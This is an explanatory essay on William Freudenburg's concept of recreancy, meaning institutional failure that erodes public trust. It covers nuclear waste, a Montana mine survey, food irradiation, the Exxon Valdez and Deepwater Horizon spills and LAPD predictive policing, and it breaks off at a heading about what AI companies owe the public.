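# Recreancy and public distrust of the institutions that manage AI risk

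## What recreancy means and why Freudenburg proposed it

Recreancy is a sociological term for an institution's failure to carry out its duties with the vigor needed to merit the trust placed in it. William Freudenburg (1951–2010), an American sociologist who studied environmental risk, introduced the term in the early 1990s to explain why many people feared technologies that experts considered safe. His main case was nuclear power and its waste. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), since the public depends on AI companies and regulators whose work few people can check.

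### The dispute over nuclear power

In the 1970s and 1980s, technical experts in the United States generally rated nuclear power as safe, and much of the public disagreed. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, published a risk study which concluded that the average citizen was less likely to be killed by a nuclear power plant than by a falling meteorite. Freudenburg and Pastor (1992) recount in *Public Responses to Technological Risks* that risk analysts widely took the study as proof that public concern had little to do with actual danger. But the Commission later withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and every value from the plants' actual operating record fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence range. The experts had been overconfident, though this alone does not show that the public's fears were correct.

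*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes surveys in which people rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky, but medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as much less risky. A general fear of radiation therefore does not fully explain the public's concern about nuclear power either. Most radiation experts rated nuclear power and waste as less dangerous than the public did, and X-rays and radon as more dangerous.

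Many experts attribute the disagreement to ignorance. According to this knowledge-deficit explanation, the public fears a technology because it lacks correct information about it, so supplying that information should reduce the fear. Undark's opinion article *To sway skeptics first listen* (2018) describes how policymakers and technical experts, frustrated by opposition to nuclear power and pesticides, looked for better ways to convey the results of their statistical models. Some commentators used harsher language. Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, cites several attacks on public "irrationality", including a 1981 *Business Week* article titled "The Nuclear Power Phobia".

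Psychologists offered a more sympathetic account. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to judge many hazards, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The two factors that stood out were how new or unfamiliar a technology seemed and how much dread its potential for catastrophe inspired. On this account, people care about features of a hazard that a count of expected deaths leaves out, rather than miscounting the deaths. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a later statement of this position, accepts that scientific literacy is important but denies that it is central to controversies over risk. But *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the psychologists' model leaves most of the variation in people's risk judgments unexplained.

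Freudenburg objected that both the charge of ignorance and the research on dread explained fear by looking at the people who were afraid and how they pictured the hazard, and that few researchers had asked whether the organizations in charge of the hazard deserved confidence. This complaint is a little too sweeping, because some psychological studies had already linked concern to inadequate institutional safeguards, as Freudenburg and Pastor themselves note. But it fairly describes most of the earlier work.

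### Dependence on specialists

Freudenburg set out the concept of recreancy in full in *Risk and Recreancy* (1993). He began by asking why public concern about technology had grown even though the risk of death had been falling for more than a century.

Freudenburg argued that both trends may come from the division of labor. As work became more specialized, engineers, doctors, food inspectors and other specialists became better at their tasks, and people lived longer as a result. Specialization also left each person dependent on many strangers. Freudenburg took this idea from the German sociologist Max Weber, who illustrated it in his lecture "Science as a Vocation" with a passenger on a streetcar. Unless the passenger is a physicist, he has no idea what makes the car move, and he does not need to know because he can count on it to run. In his thesis, *The Role of Recreancy in Predicting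 Risk Perception*, Kaikkonen (2005) quotes Weber's conclusion that a society can accumulate scientific knowledge without its members knowing more about the conditions under which they live.

Weber's passenger is calm, usually with good reason. Freudenburg drew attention to what happens when that confidence is misplaced. People who depend on specialists for clean water, safe food and reliable electricity face fewer of the old dangers, such as contaminated wells and failed harvests, but many of the dangers that remain will harm them only if a specialist does a job badly. Growing interdependence therefore increased the potential for recreancy.

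How much control people keep also matters. Freudenburg borrowed a comparison from the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had noted in 1969 that people object less to risks they take voluntarily. Smoking is far more likely to kill a given person than a nuclear accident, but smokers control their own exposure, while a reactor's neighbors must rely on its operators and regulators for protection. Freudenburg and Pastor make the same point by comparing a bank with a toxic waste incinerator. Someone who doubts a bank can invest elsewhere, or not at all, but a farm family that learns of plans for an incinerator nearby may have no choice except to accept the decision or protest.

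If people's safety depends on how an institution behaves, it is reasonable for them to pay attention to its behavior. Someone who cannot judge a reactor's design may still be able to find out whether its operator has hidden accidents before, or who would pay for a shutdown. This evidence is relevant to the size of the risk, not a distraction from the facts as the knowledge-deficit explanation implies.

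It does not follow that any particular fear is accurate. People can be terrified of a careful, honest operator or unworried by a negligent one. The fall in death rates is even an argument against alarm, since it suggests that most specialists have usually done what others relied on them to do. Freudenburg's claim still holds because it is about the potential for failure, which can grow even while actual failures remain rare. But "rational", the word he applied to risk perceptions in his article's subtitle, has to be read modestly. It is rational to ask whether the specialists are doing their duty, but whether the answer justifies fear has to be settled case by case. Freudenburg and Pastor accept that some public responses "undoubtedly are unreasonable and ill-informed", but add that it would be just as surprising if every public concern were groundless.

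### The word and its definition

Freudenburg defined recreancy as the failure of institutional actors to bring to their duties "the degree of vigor necessary to merit the societal trust they enjoy". He used the term "institutional actors" for anyone who holds a position of duty toward the wider community, whether a government agency, a company, a profession or an individual official. An inspector who visits every site on schedule but never looks closely at anything lacks that vigor, and so fits the definition even if no accident follows.

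The word comes from the Latin *re*, meaning back, and *credere*, to believe or entrust. According to Kaikkonen, Freudenburg revived it because he thought that ordinary talk of trust implied a personal kind of morality, which may not describe an institution's actions well. We look for a motive when a friend betrays a confidence, but there may be none when an agency with four hundred employees misses a leaking tank. Each employee may have followed the rules and assumed that the tank was somebody else's responsibility.

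Freudenburg made the underlying point at length in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, where he quotes an audience member at a risk conference who said that when things go wrong "it is because some individual screwed up". He regarded this as a common fallacy, plausible but often wrong, because institutions and situations can produce failures that nobody intended. For the same reason, he and Pastor treated recreancy as a more limited charge than misconduct. Misconduct implies that someone at an agency broke the rules, but an agency can be guilty of recreancy even when everyone in it acts in good faith. Recreancy can also involve bad faith, because the concept leaves motive open.

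The word does not serve this purpose perfectly. In ordinary English, a recreant is a disloyal person or a coward, according to Garg's (2020) dictionary entry, *recreant*. A reader who meets Freudenburg's term without his explanation could easily take it as the accusation he was trying to avoid.

### Competence and responsibility

Freudenburg drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber's book *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) to describe what the public expects of an institution. Barber distinguished two expectations that the word "trust" covers. People expect an institution to have the knowledge and skill its work requires (technical competence) and to put the interests of those who depend on it before its own (fiduciary responsibility). Barber also saw trust as a matter of power. People who entrust a task to an expert give up some control over it, and they expect the expert to use that control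 for their good.

Suppose a driver takes a car to a garage because the brakes feel soft. One mechanic is honest and wants to help, but has never learned to service this type of brake. The mechanic takes the job anyway and returns the car with the fault still there, which is a failure of technical competence. Another mechanic knows brakes well and sees that the car needs only a cheap adjustment, but sells the driver a complete new set. The brakes now work perfectly, but the mechanic has put the garage's income before the customer's interest, which is a failure of fiduciary responsibility.

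The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training would help the honest mechanic but would not stop the dishonest one, who needs supervision or a form of payment that does not reward unnecessary work. It also matters because outsiders can judge some failures more easily than others. A driver will probably notice faulty brakes but may not realize that new ones were unnecessary. Similarly, people who cannot check an agency's calculations may judge it mainly by whose side it seems to be on.

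### Evidence against the ignorance account

Freudenburg and Pastor assembled evidence against the knowledge-deficit explanation, which implies that opposition to nuclear power should have fallen as information spread. The US government had spent millions of dollars over decades promoting nuclear technology to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both developed and regulated civilian nuclear power, reported that nearly five million people saw its exhibits and demonstrations in 1967 alone. The public later turned against the technology anyway. Some of the steepest falls in support came after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, when people had just learned something true and important about reactors. Support dropped even in towns that already had a nuclear plant, where residents had long been more favorable than the country as a whole. Studies that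 accounted for several factors at once also cast doubt on the common belief that better-educated people were more supportive.

Freudenburg and Pastor report that campaigns to inform the public about unpopular nuclear facilities, such as waste repositories, appeared if anything to coincide with rising opposition. They cite examples from the United States, and also from Japan, Taiwan and Korea, which many observers had considered more deferential to technical authorities.

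This association does not prove that the campaigns caused the opposition. A government is most likely to launch a campaign where it already faces resistance, so growing opposition may have led to the campaigns. The announcement of a new site could also have prompted both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare similar communities with and without a campaign, measuring opinion before and after. The examples also vary in quality. For Korea, Freudenburg and Pastor rely on a news agency report.

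A campaign could make matters worse by telling people about a hazard they had not thought about, or by offending them. Kasperson (2011) told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that the habit of treating public concerns as irrational was one of the sources of distrust over nuclear waste. Freudenburg went further in *Risky Thinking* (1996), predicting that a policy of following experts' risk estimates and ignoring public concerns could damage the credibility of science and technology as a whole.

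The evidence rules out the simplest form of the knowledge-deficit explanation, in which more information reliably brings more support. A weaker form remains possible, because millions of people can walk through an exhibit and learn very little, and general education is not the same as knowledge of reactors. Experience of a technology can also move opinion in either direction. Freudenburg and Pastor note that opposition to the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada was lowest in the communities closest to the site, which had lived with atomic weapons testing. Local people may have known more, trusted the government more, or needed the jobs, so researchers would have to measure trust to show that it explains the lower opposition.

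### Recreancy, perceived recreancy and distrust

Measuring trust is a problem throughout the literature because recreancy, perceived recreancy and distrust are different things. Recreancy is an institution's actual failure to do its duty with sufficient vigor. Perceived recreancy is the belief that it failed, whether or not it did. Distrust is an expectation about what the institution will do next. A person who distrusts all government may distrust a new agency that has had no time to fail. Another may believe that a mining company neglected its duty ten years ago but trust it now because it has new managers.

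An institution can fail for years before the public realizes it. The US Department of Energy, which was responsible for the country's high-level nuclear waste, is an example. In *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks* (1991), a report for the state of Nevada, Freudenburg pointed to a long series of news stories about the department's failures to protect the environment and even to comply with the law. Estimates of the cost of cleaning up its past mistakes had already passed a hundred billion dollars. Damage on that scale takes years to accumulate, and for as long as the public didn't know about it, there was recreancy with little perceived recreancy. People can also perceive recreancy where there is none, as when a false rumor convinces a town that a well-run plant has poisoned its water.

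Kaikkonen's main criticism is that Freudenburg himself blurred this distinction. He defined recreancy as something institutions do, but in the survey analysis of his 1993 article he measured it by asking individuals how much they trusted the institutions. Their trust predicted concern about nuclear waste better than their backgrounds and ideologies did. Kaikkonen regards measuring recreancy this way as a fallacy, since answers about trust cannot establish how an institution has behaved. The criticism is correct, but it weakens Freudenburg's measure of recreancy more than his explanation of public concern, because people act on what they believe about an institution, and a survey can measure beliefs. Still, the level of trust in a poll does not prove whether a regulator has failed.

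Evidence of actual recreancy has to come from other sources, such as inspection reports, internal documents and sworn testimony. *Freudenburg Beyond Borders* uses congressional hearings and the national commission's report on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, to examine how US institutions failed in their duties. Even good records need care, because investigators usually start looking after a disaster, when the missed warnings are easy to pick out from the many that came to nothing. In his Nevada report, Freudenburg cautioned that a set of examples, even ones as dramatic as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the FBI's raid on the Department of Energy's Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, could not show whether a broader problem existed. He wrote that only a detailed and expensive investigation could begin to do that.

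## Does perceived institutional failure explain public concern?

Freudenburg tested his explanation on his main case, nuclear waste. If people worry because they doubt the institutions in charge, those who trust them least should worry most, and trust should predict worry better than age, politics or other personal characteristics do.

### The 1993 survey test

In his 1993 article, Freudenburg used survey data on how concerned people would be about a low-level radioactive waste facility near them. Kaikkonen reproduces the three questions about trust. Respondents rated their trust in:

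- current scientific and technical ability to build safe, efficient disposal sites
- the ability of private enterprise to develop safe, cost-effective sites
- national government agencies to run a system of sites safely

Freudenburg compared these answers with the respondents' sociodemographic characteristics (such as age or education) and ideological views. The comparison amounts to two regressions, which are equations that predict one answer from several others:

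Concern = a + b₁(trust in science and technology) + b₂(trust in private enterprise) + b₃(trust in the federal government) + error

Concern = c + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + error

Each x in the second equation is a sociodemographic or ideological variable. The weights, b and d, are the numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible overall. The variance explained by each equation, R², is then:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average level of concern)

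R² is 0 if the equation predicts no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if it predicts every answer exactly. Freudenburg found that trust explained about three times as much variance in concern as the sociodemographic and ideological variables combined.

That is a large difference, but we can't judge from a ratio how good either prediction was. Trust could explain 30 percent of the variance in concern and the other variables 10 percent, or the figures could be 6 percent and 2 percent, which would leave almost all of the variance unexplained.

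The wording of the questions probably also gave trust an advantage. Someone who believes that nobody can build a safe disposal site will report little trust in the ability to build one, and will be concerned about having one nearby. The two answers are nearly the same opinion, whereas a person's age or party is only remotely connected to nuclear waste. Comparing trust with knowledge of nuclear waste, or with the dread that psychologists had measured, would have been a harder test. Without that comparison, the result counts against the idea that concern mainly reflects who people are or how they vote, but it does not directly test the knowledge-deficit explanation.

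Other work on nuclear waste has reached a similar conclusion. Kaikkonen cites a 1990 study by Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that trust in the federal government's ability to manage the proposed repository in Nevada was crucial to predicting how safe people thought the repository would be.

### Trust in which institution?

Freudenburg's three questions measure trust, not actual recreancy. They do not clearly measure perceived recreancy either, because they are about what institutions can do rather than whether they have failed. A respondent who believes that every agency has done its best could still doubt that anyone can keep waste safe for thousands of years, and would then report low trust without perceiving any recreancy. The questions also do not separate Barber's two expectations, and none is directly about whether a company or agency would put the public's interests before its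 own.

Kaikkonen tried to separate these things with data from a 1998 survey about a proposed gold mine near Lincoln, Montana. The mine would have used cyanide to extract gold from heaps of ore. The survey team sampled residents of five rural communities at random and found community leaders by referral. About four-fifths of the residents and three-quarters of the leaders responded, and Kaikkonen analyzed 165 responses.

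Earlier researchers had added together the answers to ten of the survey's questions to make a single "recreancy" scale. Kaikkonen used principal components analysis to check whether the scale measured one thing, and found that it measured two. All six questions about the mining industry, including trust in mining companies and confidence in the engineers who would design the mine, formed one group, and the four questions about trust in the state environmental agency, the governor's office, the legislature and the county government formed the other.

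Kaikkonen then used both kinds of trust and two proxies for perceived recreancy to predict what the thesis calls risk perception. The proxies were people's answers about how satisfied they were with the effectiveness of county government and whether public health and safety agencies could respond to a mine accident in a way that protected the public. The table gives each predictor's simple correlation with risk perception and its standardized effect with the other three predictors held constant.

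| Predictor | Simple correlation | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mining industry | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trust in government | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Belief that agencies could handle a mine accident | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with county government | −0.15 | −0.03 |

The four predictors together explained 69 percent of the variance, but only trust in the mining industry had a statistically significant direct effect. Trust in government might still matter indirectly. People who trusted the government also tended to trust the industry, perhaps because they expected regulators to supervise it.

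However, the study measured whether respondents would vote for the mine if an election were held that day. A miner who needs work might vote yes while thinking the project dangerous, so the study is better evidence about support for a mine than about perceived risk.

The measures of perceived recreancy are weak too. Kaikkonen treated the question about accident response as a measure of failure by the mining industry, partly because it came at the end of a set of questions about mining. But the question names public health and safety agencies, and it is about a future accident rather than a past failure. Answers to it explained 53 percent of the variance in trust in the industry, which Kaikkonen took as a sign that perceived failure lowers trust. But they may only show that people who were optimistic about one aspect of the mine were optimistic about others.

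Kaikkonen's more useful result is the difference between industry and government. Freudenburg had kept his three institutions separate, and combining them would have hidden this difference. *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception*, a study of people living near a petrochemical complex, gives a reason to expect it. Companies create the hazard and are the first to manage it, while public bodies authorize and monitor the companies. Residents can therefore believe that the companies have neglected their duty but the public bodies have not, or the reverse.

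### Does distrust cause concern, or concern cause distrust?

Trust and concern would also be correlated if concern caused distrust. A person who hates the idea of a mine using cyanide near a trout river may conclude that no decent company would propose it. In that case, improving the company's conduct might change very little.

Kaikkonen reviews several studies from 2003 that raise the possibility that people's attitudes toward a technology shape their trust. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl studied genetically modified food and found that existing attitudes predicted perceived risk better than trust did. People who already favored the technology were more likely to trust the source of the information they received. Viklund found that the link between trust and perceived risk varied in strength across four countries, and argued that it was unclear whether trust or attitude came first.

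Frewer and colleagues studied trust in sources of information, not trust in whoever controls a hazard. People can doubt a leaflet about reactors and still think the local operator is careful. But Frewer and colleagues' objection also applies to Freudenburg's and Kaikkonen's tests, because a survey that measures trust and concern at the same time cannot show which changed first.

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, whose 2003 study of electromagnetic fields Kaikkonen describes, also argued that the word "trust" covers two different attitudes. They used "trust" for a willingness to rely on the judgment of people who share one's values, and "confidence" for a belief, based on past performance, that someone will do a job well. They concluded that Freudenburg's recreancy was about confidence rather than trust.

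This distinction affects what an institution could do about public concern. If concern depends on confidence, a long record of safe operation should reduce it. If it depends on shared values, a company with an excellent record may still face opposition from people who think it cares only about profit. Recreancy involves both. Technical competence is close to confidence, but fiduciary responsibility concerns whose interests an institution serves, and people may judge that partly by its values. In the Montana survey, the questions about trust and confidence in the mining industry did not separate statistically. This is only modest evidence against the distinction, because the questions were not designed to test it.

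The best reply to the causal objection comes from cases where people changed their minds after learning of a failure. Kaikkonen describes research by Zavestoski and colleagues on the Woonasquatucket River in Rhode Island, which local industries had long used as a dump. Residents knew this and had come to accept pollution as part of living there. Then they learned that the Environmental Protection Agency had known how contaminated the river was and had not told them. They stopped trusting the agency's information and came to see the river as more dangerous. A general dislike of pollution does not easily explain the change, since they had lived with it for years.

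In *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal*, Beamish (2001) found something similar at Guadalupe Dunes in California. The oil company Unocal's pipes had leaked petroleum thinner into the sand for about four decades, and as much as 20 million gallons collected above the groundwater. Few residents said the spill had seriously damaged their health. Residents' sense of danger came more from how companies and government agencies had mishandled this and earlier oil problems. They reasoned that institutions that had failed to prevent one leak or deal with it promptly could not be relied on to prevent the next.

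These cases make it hard to argue that distrust is only a by-product of disliking a technology, but they do not show how often the process works this way. Researchers choose such places because something went wrong there, and people explaining their fears to an interviewer may give the reasons that sound most sensible. Beamish's interviewees also included environmental activists, some of whom may have distrusted oil companies before they heard of the leak.

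Perceived institutional failure and public distrust probably influence each other. *Tangled Webs of Trust*, an interview study of risk regulation in England, describes how distrust, once established, affects how people interpret later events and leads them to avoid the officials who might have changed their minds. One interviewee recalled a resident who bought noise-monitoring equipment because the county council, the Environment Agency and the energy company Cuadrilla all denied that there was a problem. Such a denial looks like further evidence of neglect to someone who already distrusts a regulator, though it might reassure someone who trusts the regulator.

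Later reviews have not settled how much of the correlation between trust and concern comes from trust affecting concern and how much from the reverse. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of respondents, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. He calls for experiments on whether trust is a consequence of people's attitudes. One such experiment could describe the same waste facility to everyone but randomly vary the operator's safety record, then keep the operator the same and randomly vary the technology. The results could support both Freudenburg, if the safety record changed people's concern, and his critics, if the technology changed people's trust in the operator.

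Freudenburg's argument about control would predict some of the variation between hazards. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, trust may mean little more than confidence in their own skill when people control a risk themselves, but it becomes part of how they judge the risk when others control it.

### Tests on food

Stephen Sapp, a sociologist at Iowa State University, turned Freudenburg's idea into a hypothesis that he called the recreancy theorem. It is not a theorem in the mathematical sense. Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, summarize it as the claim that trust in an institution depends on its perceived competence and on confidence that it will act with integrity. In its simplest form:

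Trust = a + b(perceived competence) + c(perceived fiduciary responsibility) + error

People who trust an institution should be more willing to accept a technology it manages. Harper and Weber also list benevolence, or concern for citizens' welfare, as a separate part of trust, though Barber's definition of fiduciary responsibility already includes it. The equation improves on Freudenburg's test because it measures the two expectations separately, so researchers can compare b with c.

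Sapp's tests concerned food, where shoppers depend on farmers, processors and inspectors they never meet. Sapp and Downing-Matibag (2009), in *Consumer acceptance of food irradiation*, surveyed one adult in each of 116 households around Minneapolis during the first large-scale market test of irradiated food. Irradiation kills bacteria by exposing food to radiation. Consumers had been slow to accept it despite endorsements from many health organizations and extensive education campaigns. The researchers followed the households over time to test whether trust in institutions helped explain acceptance after accounting for perceived risk and sociodemographic variables. They concluded that the recreancy theorem "might provide a valid conceptual approach".

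This test is stricter than the 1993 test because it controls for perceived risk. It implies that trust is more than a belief that the product is safe. But the sample was small, with 116 households in one city, and a shopper can refuse irradiated food far more easily than a town can refuse a waste site.

The evidence on which expectation matters more comes largely from an interested party. The Center for Food Integrity, a group supported by farm organizations and food companies, surveyed 2,008 US adults in 2007. *U.S. consumers ignorant of farmers' role and influence in food chain* (Bennett, 2008) quotes its chief executive as saying that ethics and similar values drove trust more than skill did, often "by a factor of five". The Center's *2011 Consumer Trust Research* (2011) puts shared values at three to five times the importance of competence, citing research with Iowa State University published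 in *Rural Sociology*. The Center calls shared values "confidence", the word that Siegrist and his colleagues used for beliefs about performance.

The finding is plausible, because shoppers cannot inspect a slaughterhouse but may have a strong opinion about whether its owners would cut corners. Still, the exact ratio deserves little weight. If nearly everyone thinks that food companies are competent, answers about competence will vary little and so cannot explain much of the variation in trust. Competence could still be essential to trust, and might become the main issue after a poisoning outbreak. People who think a company is honest also tend to think it is skilled, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two beliefs. Shared values are also not quite the same as fiduciary responsibility, since a farmer may share a customer's values and still neglect to test the well.

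Another food survey, *The effects of social trust on consumer perceptions of food safety*, polled 289 adults in the Minneapolis area by mail. It found that trust affected worry, an emotional response, but not concern, a more considered assessment of risk. This fits poorly with Freudenburg's argument that people reasonably take an institution's reliability into account when they assess a risk. If the result held more widely, trust would influence how people feel about a hazard more than what they conclude about it.

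*Gene-Edited Food Adoption Intentions and Institutional Trust in the US* (Lindberg, 2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults and found that willingness to adopt gene-edited food depended heavily on trust in the institutions overseeing it, especially university scientists. The 29 percent who were likely to adopt it had high trust in government food regulators and the biotechnology industry. A nearly equal number were unlikely to adopt it, and distrusted the regulatory system but favored consumer and environmental groups. This selective distrust suggests that general cynicism was not the cause. But the direction of causation remains unclear, because people who dislike gene editing have an obvious reason to prefer the groups that criticize it.

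### Blame and distrust after oil spills

Repeated surveys after a disaster can show whether distrust of an institution rises and falls with the belief that it failed. In *It's Not Whether You Win or Lose*, Cope, Slack and colleagues (2016) analyzed four waves of a household survey about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 after an explosion on a rig drilling for BP. They use "recreancy" to mean the public's perception of failure, so their results do not measure what BP actually did.

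Between 2010 and 2013, respondents' odds of blaming BP and of blaming the federal government stayed roughly steady, while blame of state government increased. Distrust of both BP and the federal government was high, but the odds of distrusting them were significantly lower three years after the spill.

This is good evidence that perceived recreancy and distrust are different attitudes. Time alone gives people no reason to stop blaming BP for what it did in 2010, but their distrust can fall if the company behaves better or if they stop thinking about the danger. The trend does not show which of these happened on the Gulf coast. Either way, a researcher who measures perceived recreancy by asking about trust could report that it had declined when people still blamed BP as much as before.

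Fishing households were more likely than others to blame and distrust the institutions. Cope and colleagues regard this as strongly consistent with the theory, since these families depended most on the waters that BP and the government were supposed to protect. However, these families also had the most to lose from the spill, and anger at lost income could produce the same answers. The first survey took place after the spill had begun, so it could not establish how much these households had trusted BP beforehand.

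Beliefs about institutional failure can last for two decades. Ritchie and Gill studied Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town affected by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Ritchie interviewed 48 people there in 2002 and 2003, and the two researchers interviewed 35 of them again in 2009 and 2010. In the later interviews, people still believed that institutions had failed them. The researchers connect these failures to a loss of people's basic sense of security, conflict within the town and weaker ties between neighbors.

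Ritchie and Gill selected their interviewees by set criteria rather than at random, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of the town held these beliefs. Residents felt that institutions had failed them in the 1989 spill and again during the cleanup and the long litigation that followed, which gave them new grievances years later.

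## How institutions fail in their duties, and the record of AI companies and regulators

The residents of Cordova believed that institutions had failed them, and the history of the *Exxon Valdez* spill largely supports that belief. Freudenburg and his colleagues used this spill and other cases to explain several ways that institutions come to neglect their duties. Each has signs that an outsider can look for before anything goes wrong.

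### Atrophy of vigilance

Freudenburg used the term "atrophy of vigilance" for the decline of care in an organization after a long period without visible failure. He argued that such a period helped cause the *Exxon Valdez* accident. Over more than a decade, about 8,000 tankers had used the port of Valdez without a catastrophe. Just after midnight on March 24, 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef that sailors had known about for two centuries and that was marked by a flashing red light. The captain was in his quarters, and the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching their radar.

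Institutions fail in their duties partly out of boredom and partly to save money. Almost no organization exists mainly to make its own operations safe, so when money is short, managers tend to cut safety work before production. The Coast Guard had reduced its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36. Alyeska, the oil company consortium that runs the Alaska pipeline, had disbanded its emergency response team in 1982. Alaska's environmental agency had gone to a four-day week after oil prices crashed in 1986.

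Cuts to safety spending are hard to argue against because successful prevention has no visible result. A manager who asks what the emergency team achieved last year will hear that there was no emergency, which would also be true if the team had been unnecessary. Freudenburg expected safety spending to shrink until an accident proved that the cuts had gone too far, then to jump and start shrinking again. He based this on reasoning and examples rather than measurements. A smaller staff can also mean that people have become better at the job, so the warning sign is an organization that cuts its precautions only because nothing has happened yet.

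Managers may also never hear about a danger that their staff have noticed. Freudenburg illustrated this by supposing a correlation of 0.7 between what an employee knows about an issue and what the employee's supervisor knows. If each level learns only from the level below, the correlation across *n* levels is 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.49 after two levels and 0.08 after seven. The 0.7 is an assumption, but the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a real example of the problem. Technicians had warned against launching in cold weather, and the people at the top of NASA reported that they had never heard these concerns.

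### Self-interest where "safe" has no sharp boundary

Regulators often have to choose a number, such as the highest permitted level of a chemical in drinking water, when the evidence doesn't settle what it should be. Freudenburg and Pastor describe a wide "grey area" between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. People who live near a facility want the limit at the cautious end, and the industry wants it at the other. An agency that has few staff and faces persistent lobbyists will find it easier to lean toward the industry if the public isn't paying attention, even if nobody takes a bribe. Freudenburg and Pastor suggest that for every agency an industry has clearly captured, dozens more give economic interests the benefit of the doubt, though they offer no count.

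Ordinary scientific caution can have the same effect, as Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) argue in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*. Scientists usually want 95 percent confidence before concluding that something causes harm. That standard reduces false alarms but makes scientists more likely to miss real dangers, especially in small communities.

Suppose that a town would normally have one case of a rare cancer in a decade, and that polluted water triples the risk. If cases occur independently and their average number is *m*, the chance of seeing four or more is:

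P(4 or more) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

With clean water (*m* = 1), four or more cases would occur about 2 percent of the time, and three or more about 8 percent. Investigators who insist on 95 percent confidence therefore need at least four cases. But with polluted water (*m* = 3), four or more cases occur only about 35 percent of the time, so the investigators would find "no proof of harm" in almost two-thirds of towns where the water had tripled the risk.

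In 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control counted 12 cases of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, compared with an expected 5.3, but did not consider the evidence strong enough to blame the town's contaminated wells. Residents and Harvard statisticians gathered more data and found a link. The state health department agreed with them about the leukemia some 14 years after the federal report.

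An outsider can look at which side an agency requires to prove its case. An agency that always demands proof of harm, and never proof of safety, has decided in advance who will be harmed by its mistakes. Still, demanding proof of harm can be reasonable if a rule would itself be costly or dangerous. Freudenburg and colleagues deliberately chose disputes in which the case for regulation was strong, so their examples cannot show how common the problem is.

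### Safety plans that reassure more than they protect

Five official contingency plans covered an oil spill in Prince William Sound, where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* examines Alyeska's plan, which was 248 pages long. About two-thirds of those pages were maps and lists of equipment, and only two gave details on a large spill. Alyeska called such a spill "highly unlikely" and included the two pages because state regulators insisted. It assumed light winds, perfect communication and full cooperation between agencies, and predicted that crews would recover half the oil at sea.

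Alyeska had unloaded its only barge for carrying boom, the floating barrier used to contain oil, and reloading delayed it by ten hours. Only 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant were on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. The sea was calm for the first two days, within the conditions Alyeska had assumed, so bad weather does not excuse the plan's failure.

Clarke considers greed an inadequate explanation because the state's environmental agency had approved the plan. Years without a disaster had convinced both companies and regulators that a large spill would not happen, and the plan's thickness gave the impression that somebody had prepared for one anyway. A plan is suspect if it works only when everything goes well, particularly if nobody has tested it. Alyeska had held drills, but some went so badly that they should have been a warning.

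### Diversionary reframing

An institution that neglects its duty can expect criticism, which may force it to do better. Freudenburg and Pastor call this the "laxity-legitimacy loop," in which public deference lets an agency relax, accidents follow, and the public stops deferring. An agency can escape this pressure without improving if it persuades people that its critics are ignorant, emotional or selfish, because people then don't expect it to act on those critics' complaints.

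*Weapons of mass distraction*, which Freudenburg wrote with Margarita Alario, calls this tactic diversionary reframing and compares it to a magician's misdirection. Diversionary reframing means answering criticism by changing the subject, especially to whether the critics are legitimate. For example, when residents of Middlesboro, Kentucky, organized to clean up a stream that even the state agreed a tannery had polluted, the local newspaper ran an editorial urging them to be objective and rational.

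Some critics are ignorant or selfish, and an institution is entitled to say so. The sign of diversion is that the institution talks about the critics without answering their criticism, though this does not prove that the critics are right.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

Harper and Weber applied Sapp's recreancy theorem to an early case of automated decision-making. In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department began using LASER, a program that gave people points for factors such as gang membership, violent crimes and contacts with officers. The department published the names and photographs of the highest scorers in bulletins of "chronic offenders" so that officers could find them. It also bought PredPol, software that predicted where burglaries and car thefts would occur.

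The Los Angeles Police Department told the public little about how its predictive policing programs, LASER and PredPol, worked. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition requested records on LASER in 2017 and 2018 and received many of them only after it sued. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited LASER and found that 44 percent of the people labeled chronic offenders had either one arrest for a violent crime or none. Black and Latino people made up 84 percent of the active list. The department ended LASER that year. It ended PredPol in 2020, citing the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic.

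Harper and Weber conclude that the department failed in its fiduciary responsibility by keeping the program secret from residents and not preventing misuse. The secrecy supports this, but the 44 percent figure is at least as much evidence of incompetence, since the program was meant to find repeat violent offenders and often found other people. The 84 percent figure is harder to interpret without knowing who lived in the areas where the program operated and who had committed violent crimes there.

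Harper and Weber also define fiduciary responsibility as something the public perceives, but LASER ran for eight years before the audit, and its labels may have been just as poor when few residents knew about them. As a remedy, Harper and Weber propose that police explain how they interpret a system's predictions and what they do as a result. This would help residents detect a failure, but openness alone would not make the predictions accurate.

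### What AI companies owe the public

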